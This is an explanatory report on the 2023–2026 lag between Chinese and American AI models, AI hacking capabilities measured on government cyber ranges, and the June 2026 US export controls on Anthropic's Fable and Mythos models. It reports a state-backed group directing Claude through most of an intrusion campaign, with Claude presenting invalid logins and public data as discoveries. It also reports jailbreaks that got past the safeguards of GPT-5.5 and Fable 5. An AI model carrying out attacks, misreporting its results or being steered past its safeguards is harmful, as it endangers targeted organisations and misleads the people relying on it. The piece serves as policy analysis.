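Epoch AI calculated how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones on each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, then took the average. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which came out that April.

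The four-month estimate covers January 1 to May 28, 2026, and compares the best open-weight model with the best closed one. This is almost the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. The main difference from the seven-month estimate is a more generous rule for catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Epoch says the lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright. Most of the apparent improvement from seven months to four therefore comes from the rule, and Chinese developers may have gained very little.

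The average gap over those five months was eight index points. With a lag of four months, that implies the American frontier was advancing by two points a month. At one point a month, the same lag would have meant a gap of only four points. When progress speeds up, a country's models can therefore fall further behind in capability while staying the same number of months behind.

But two points a month overstates the actual pace of improvement. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, or about one point a month. The generous rule for catching up shortens the lag without changing the gap, so dividing the gap by the lag exaggerates the pace. This also suggests that four months is a low estimate of how long American developers had been at the level of the best open models.

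Epoch says the true gap may also be larger because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and because leading American companies do not always release their best models.

### Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

V4 Pro was the larger of two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI ran the weights on its own rented chips, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To make sure that it had set the model up properly, it first repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result. It then gave V4 and several American models nine tests in five subjects. Seven of them are shown here, with results as percentages:

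| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking-contest problems) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
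| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Combined score, in points | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead of V4, should succeed 76 percent of the time. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's finding that V4 performs at a similar overall level to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. CAISI still called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

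DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months is based on reasoning tests, chiefly in mathematics, science and competitive programming. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February and March 2026. Based on the release dates, the lag is between two and five months, slightly shorter than DeepSeek's estimate. DeepSeek also tested V4 on 30 programming tasks from its engineers' work. V4 solved 67 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, solved 70 percent.

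American commentators tended to side with CAISI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found the release consistent with an American lead of about seven months. *DeepSeek V4*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, repeated DeepSeek's range and added "though we think it feels further."

### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI's explanation is that DeepSeek reported the tests on which V4 did well. CAISI's results support this. V4 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 or close to it in science and ahead of it in mathematics, but 14 to 17 points behind on hacking problems, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. Percentage points may exaggerate the contrast, because two models that both score above 90 percent cannot be far apart even if one is much better. Comparing odds of success mostly avoids this problem,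 and V4 was still weaker on the tests DeepSeek left out. GPT-5.5's odds were between 1.3 and 2.7 times V4's on GPQA, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, and between 4.4 and 5.2 times V4's on the three omitted tests.

The reason is less clear, but developers may be training toward well-known public tests. Training a model on very similar problems, even without the test's answers, will make it look better than it is until someone gives it an unfamiliar test. Two of the three tests on which V4 did badly, PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2, have questions that are not public. But V4 did just as badly on the third, a hacking test that CAISI built from problems on an Arizona State University teaching platform and doesn't list among its held-out tests.

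GPT-5.4 mini's results also cast some doubt on the idea that tuning models to public tests is a Chinese habit. This small American model scored 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench, a slightly steeper drop than V4's from 74 to 44. The two models scored the same on hacking problems. OpenAI may tune its small models to public tests as well, or weaker models from any country may manage familiar problems and fail at unfamiliar ones, which PortBench is better at showing. In either case, public tests overstate V4's ability, which supports a longer lag than DeepSeek's estimate, but only the first explanation has any bearing on how DeepSeek trained the model.

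The choice of American models for comparison affects the gap in points but not the eight-month gap. DeepSeek compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's table included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on the same day that V4 became available. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points and Opus 4.6 by 199. The eight-month figure depends on when an American model was at V4's level, and GPT-5.5 is far above that level.

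CAISI tested V4 and the American models at their highest effort settings, which control how much computing a model uses on a problem before it answers. Most recent models have such settings, and a tester could make almost any of them look bad by leaving the setting low. V4's score on a hard general exam rises from 7.7 percent with no such reasoning to 37.7 percent at the highest setting. The software around the model may have added slightly to V4's lag. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 scored 80.6 percent in DeepSeek's testing and 74 in CAISI's, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 80.8 and 79, so CAISI's setup evidently lowered V4's score more than Opus's. CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', partly because it limits how much text a model may process.

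Epoch includes only models with enough public results, so if an American company keeps its best model private, the measured gap is too small. A secret model that is far ahead of China's best does not affect the lag, as with GPT-5.5. But if American companies regularly wait longer than Chinese ones between finishing a model and releasing it, the true lag is longer than the release dates suggest. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month. There is little evidence on how long Chinese developers wait.

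The choice of index may have the largest effect on a model's measured lag, and can triple it. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated its lag on two indexes, using the same method, American competitors and release dates. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for business customers, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to short programming problems and tasks in which models use tools, where Chinese developers have concentrated their efforts.

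### Does CAISI have an interest in the result?

Some critics distrusted the eight-month estimate because it came from CAISI. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, published by the German technology site The Decoder, says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda." The suspicion is reasonable, because a long Chinese lag makes the chip controls of CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, look successful. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Lutnick re-established the body under its present name in June 2025. That autumn, CAISI announced its first report on DeepSeek with a headline that included the words "Shortcomings and Risks."

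CAISI replies that it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not pick them based on their results. It also published findings that favored DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Outsiders can repeat much of the work because V4's weights and several of the tests are public.

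This answers the charge of picking tests afterward, but choices made in advance can also favor one side. CAISI gives each of its five subjects the same weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, so each of those tests counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics tests counts for a fifteenth. About half the weight falls on the three tests where V4 was furthest behind. Equal weights are a natural choice, and nothing suggests that CAISI chose them to hurt DeepSeek, but someone who gave mathematics more weight than abstract puzzles would calculate a shorter lag from the same results. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, because CAISI has to keep the questions secret for the test to be useful. The hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the problems.

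The Decoder's other objection is that CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because CAISI's points measure the gap in level, which grows when progress speeds up even if the lag in time stays the same. American models took six months to gain the 200 points from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and less than three months to gain the next 260, up to GPT-5.5. A Chinese developer that stayed eight months behind throughout would have fallen further behind in points. The Artificial Analysis index cannot go above 100, so it tends to compress the differences between the best models' scores.

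Epoch is the better check on CAISI, because it uses different tests and does not answer to the Commerce Department. It estimated a lag of seven months on average over the long run, and six months for early 2026 under the stricter rule. CAISI's estimate was eight months, so political bias could account for a month or two at most. DeepSeek's upper estimate was also six months, though it too has an interest in the result. All of these figures describe general ability, but a government worried about misuse cares mostly about hacking. V4 solved 32 percent of CAISI's hacking problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. AISI measured the lag in hacking separately in the summer.

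## November 2025 to June 2026: alarm over AI models that can hack

Governments had long expected AI to help hackers, but only gradually. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that until 2027 AI would mostly improve existing ways of breaking into computers, and that in the near term only very capable states could make full use of it in advanced operations. A hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 partly fitted this forecast. The attackers apparently worked for a state and used familiar tools, but an AI model carried out most of the campaign.

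Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a hacking campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic's model Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

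Claude also reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check all its results. Anthropic considers such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have few ways to check Anthropic's account. The company did not explain how it identified the group, and it estimated Claude's share of the work from its own analysis of the group's requests. The disclosure embarrassed Anthropic but also advertised how capable Claude was.

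The hackers, who had Chinese state backing, used an American model, Anthropic's Claude, even though Chinese models were free to download. This suggests that Claude was better for the job. Anthropic could not tell whether the group was also using other companies' models, because it cannot see how people use them. Anthropic closed the group's accounts. But the group's own work had gone into connecting widely available security tools to the model, so it could presumably switch to an open-weight model, which has no accounts to close, once one was good enough.

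### Half an attack for £65

The campaign showed what a model could do with people directing it, but British officials also wanted to know how far one could get alone. AISI and the NCSC wrote a post on the subject, which the NCSC published in March 2026 and AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on that post, AISI had tested seven models on a 32-step attack in a cyber range that imitates a company's network. The steps ran from first exploring the network to taking it over completely.

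The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8 steps on average, or 15.6 with more time. Its best attempt reached step 22. Eighteen months earlier, the best model had completed fewer than two steps. An attempt cost about £65, and an attacker could get further by using more computing power, without needing more skill.

But none of the seven models finished the attack, and the £65 covered about half of it. The models lost track of long operations, and the same model could do well in one attempt and badly in the next. They also set off many security alerts, which a company with good monitoring would probably notice.

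### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in that software, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

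Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

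No government had ordered this restriction, although Anthropic was discussing the model with American officials. The company therefore decided for itself who counted as a defender, and all 11 launch partners were based in the United States. People everywhere benefit when these partners fix their software, but a foreign ministry could not use the model to check its own old systems. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October the company moved the project's members into a broader program, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

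AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks, which are separate problems that each require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could solve tasks at this level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the whole network on the 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second range, which imitates an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary computers that came before the industrial equipment.

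AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The test range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

In a blog post the following week, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) called the improvement real but incremental and noted that Opus 4.6's best attempt had not been far behind. The average scores partly support him. But the attacker's goal on this range is a protected database at the end, which an attacker who completes 22 steps doesn't reach. The change from never finishing to finishing in three attempts out of ten therefore matters more than it appears from the averages.

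AISI also tracks how long a task a model can handle. It estimates how much time a human expert would need for each of its separate hacking tasks, and then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. With a doubling time of d months, the length grows over a year by a factor of

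2<sup>12/d</sup>

This gives 2.8 for the older estimate and 5.9 for the newer one. At the faster pace, the models of a developer seven months behind the leader can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's can.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, puts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a new trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so the tests had become too easy to measure how good the models were.

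### OpenAI releases a comparable model

OpenAI, an American company, was the first developer to match Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. It released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and anyone could use the model through ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had solved 52.4 percent.

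The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. AISI's own two figures for Mythos Preview, 73 percent in April and 68.6 percent in this comparison, are further apart than that. The 32-step range did not clearly separate the models either, at least at first:

| Model | Expert-level tasks solved | Complete network takeovers | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
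| Claude Opus 4.6 | no figure | none | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 73%, later 68.6% | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | no figure | 6 of 10 attempts | no figure |

AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and in six hours its researchers developed a jailbreak, or way around them, that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

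Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had expected other companies to follow Anthropic. In her response to Mythos Preview, reported by Computer Weekly, she noted that OpenAI was expanding its own program of special access for defenders, and said the government should plan for rapid improvement over the next year. The Decoder suggested, based on GPT-5.5's scores, that Anthropic's caution had been unnecessary, or that its real reason for holding back Mythos Preview was a shortage of computing power.

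That conclusion depends on the version of Mythos Preview. AISI received a newer version and reported in May that it took over the network in six of ten attempts. It also completed the industrial range, which no model had done before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts, two equally good models could easily differ by three successes, but other tests also showed a gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one Project Glasswing members were using, so the model Anthropic withheld was better than the one GPT-5.5 had matched.

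### Was the jump as large as Anthropic claimed?

In its review, Epoch AI separated two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together: finding flaws in software and writing exploits. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single hacking score, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Since the two models came out about two weeks apart, GPT-5.5 was roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview. The likely ranges are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5's.

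Some of the early confusion came from tests that had become too easy. Epoch AI could see the difference only after researchers released harder tests of exploit writing.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded for 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organizations had just begun an expensive search, with up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer library that other AI tools had already checked. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than those tools.

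The security company AISLE went further and claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. AISLE sells a competing service, and recognizing a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Still, Epoch AI concluded that models had been very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. It thought the new model's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves a lot of time for the people who check the results.

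An attacker needs to both find and exploit a flaw, while a defender can often repair one without knowing how to exploit it. The clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, the ability that attackers need more. Defenders also gain from it, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thought that if such a model became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

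### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Ten days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agency heads wrote, without defining what would have happened by then. They added that AI was already making attacks easier for less skilled people and shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack.

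They addressed the warning to leaders, including company boards and executives, and asked organizations to do five things:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- limit who can use critical systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen

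They also urged defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws earlier and watch for unusual behavior. They admitted that the five actions were not new. An organization that follows this advice will be safer even if the forecast is wrong.

The agency heads offered no evidence for the forecast, such as a test or an attack, and did not mention Anthropic, Mythos or China. Intelligence agencies often can't publish what they know, but readers had to take the urgency on trust. The best public support came from AISI, which had shown the month before that models' hacking abilities were doubling within months. However, AISI had cautioned that it did not know how these abilities would translate to real systems with defenders.

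### Cheaper models from China and Japan

Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models also helped explain the urgency and fear behind the warning. According to Axios, developers in both countries had come closer to Mythos with much cheaper models, and faster than intelligence agencies expected. Axios did not name the officials, so it is hard to know how widely their colleagues shared this view.

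Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted the most attention of any Chinese model. Axios noted that it ranked alongside GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, at about a fifth of the running cost, and second among all models on a web development ranking. Neither ranking measures hacking ability, which government testers examined that summer.

The only Japanese system Axios named was Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It is an orchestrator, a program that hands work to other companies' publicly available models and switches between them. Sakana AI claimed that this gave customers Mythos-level performance "without the risk of export controls." If Washington blocked one American model, Fugu Ultra could use another.

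Sakana AI's claim is weak evidence that Japan had caught up, because the company was describing its own product, and that product relied partly on models that American companies had trained. If the US government blocked access to all of those, Fugu Ultra would have to use models from elsewhere. Its design is a better argument against restricting one model at a time, because a customer who loses access to the best model may recover some of its capability by combining several weaker ones.

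Officials could also have been wrong about the models that Chinese developers had not released. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that these developers might have private models that were "really, really good." Nobody outside China can rule this out. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* also reports the opposing view that China lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, close to the estimates that Epoch AI and CAISI had made from public tests.

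### Do hackers need a frontier model?

Sceptics of the alarm argue that most attackers don't need a model like Mythos, because unpatched software and exposed passwords are so common. An official from GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, similarly said in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* that AI lets attackers move "faster, not necessarily smarter."

In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as using exposed login details. Martin also found that software makers had released security updates at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

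This is a fair objection to the idea that AI was about to cause a disaster, but it is less reassuring about ordinary crime, because even a weaker model can exploit old weaknesses cheaply and in many places at once. The hackers in the 2025 campaign also used ordinary tools, and AI mainly gave them speed and scale.

AI may also increase the number of people able to carry out attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how a coding tool can now write and run programs that a beginner could not have written alone. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in a target system. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June paper introducing an open set of cyber ranges, found that frontier systems completed a meaningful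 share of realistic tasks but could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish, so beginners could not count on a model to do everything.

Google disrupted the first known campaign to use an exploit developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

The lack of a visible rise in attacks by September is also hard to interpret, because three months is too short to decide between the possible explanations. Defenders may have repaired the most useful flaws first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools, and spies try not to be noticed. Or the abilities that models show on undefended test networks may be less useful against real companies.

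Later tests weakened one technical objection, that testers had built the ranges around flaws for the models to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, in which the testers had planted no flaw. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC called for a response to what it described as a major step change in AI's hacking ability.

If the sceptics are right about how most break-ins happen, withholding Mythos Preview did little to prevent ordinary crime, because criminals could use a much weaker model against badly maintained systems. The restriction would mainly have protected organizations that keep their software up to date, since an attacker may need a new flaw and a working exploit to break in. Their protection would depend on how soon someone published the weights of a model that could find such flaws and write the exploits.

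## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to two models

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided for itself who could use its Mythos models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in such decisions if the developer agreed. According to Compliance Week, the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Developers could give federal agencies access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it, and would work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The period was reportedly cut from 90 days after companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

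Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House said it was not creating any mandatory licensing. Ten days after that statement, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on one company.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders. Anyone could use Fable 5. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still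 not reach anything dangerous.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

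Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models kept working. Companies that used Fable through a cloud provider lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic and the provider could not prevent the shutdown.

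Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. The main change, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), was that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the model again too. About 100 organizations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, and all of them were American. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was initially releasing its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

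On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Accounts differ on what happened to Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) wrote in July that the department had only partially reversed the restriction, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe Mythos 5 as released only to approved American institutions. But in the passage of the letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), a license is "no longer required" for "the Mythos or Fable models," and Anthropic confirmed that day that the controls on both were gone. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organizations approved on June 26, however, and was still coordinating with the government about other partners, including foreign ones. After June 30, then, an arrangement between the company and the government, rather than a license requirement, limited foreign access to Mythos 5.

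| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| June 26 | Still off | About 100 approved American organizations |
| July 1 | Open to the public worldwide, no license needed | No license needed, but Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the government |

According to a Reuters report carried by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

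This made the June 2 order look less voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says the real question for the industry is how voluntary the order is. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, largely answered it at a House hearing in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path laid out in the executive order.

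### How an export rule reached a running service

BIS usually controls exports through public lists of types of products and technology, which exporters check to see whether they need a license to send an item to a given country. Lutnick used a faster tool, the "is-informed" letter, in which the government privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain future exports. The public gets no notice or chance to comment. BIS had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, including some of Nvidia's in 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, they typically concern particular customers and often come before a broader public rule. Kessler told the House committee that the letters also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

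Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows a license requirement for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought this risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but they knew of no precedent for using a rule about those countries to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

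It was also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Companies had taken three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, to mean that a foreigner's remote use of American software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The withdrawn controls of January 2025 were consistent with this view, since they covered the transfer of a model's weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that authority.

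The government relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cut off foreigners inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this covers a chatbot. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and a Fable user sees only answers, not the weights or source code.

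The government could reply that a competitor with enough of a model's answers can train a similar model on them. According to the essay, this argument is also weak. The rules expressly say that giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can, with a lot of effort, work backward from the program to its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, and a model's answer might count as such information. On this theory, the government may control dangerous answers, but it could ban all foreign use of Fable only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop them. The legal case therefore depended on how serious the reported jailbreak was, which the two sides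 disputed.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The department lifted the requirement a week later, so courts may not rule on its legality until the department sends another such letter.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what standard the department had applied and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

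### A jailbreak and a suspected Chinese user

News reports gave two reasons for the order. The better documented one began with Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on June 11. It is unclear whether Amazon had looked for such prompts on its own initiative, since one of Politico's sources said the government had asked it for feedback on the model.

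David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours." The person close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei talked to officials several times before the order and told them that the jailbreak was narrow, so he knew they were worried, but he may not have expected an export ban that evening.

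On June 12, Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about. On June 30, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but it named the models and had reviewed the evidence with both Amazon and the government.

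If Anthropic is right, the order didn't stop anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers had done, because a Chinese model could do it too. The jailbreak may still have been dangerous, because someone who finds one gap in a safeguard may find a wider one, and Anthropic itself considered the model behind Fable's safeguards better at hacking than any other. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that its own teams, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of hacking abilities.

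The second reported reason is much less certain. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not find out which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. Nolan wrote in a summary that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article, as updated on June 13, does not support this. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the order with the company.

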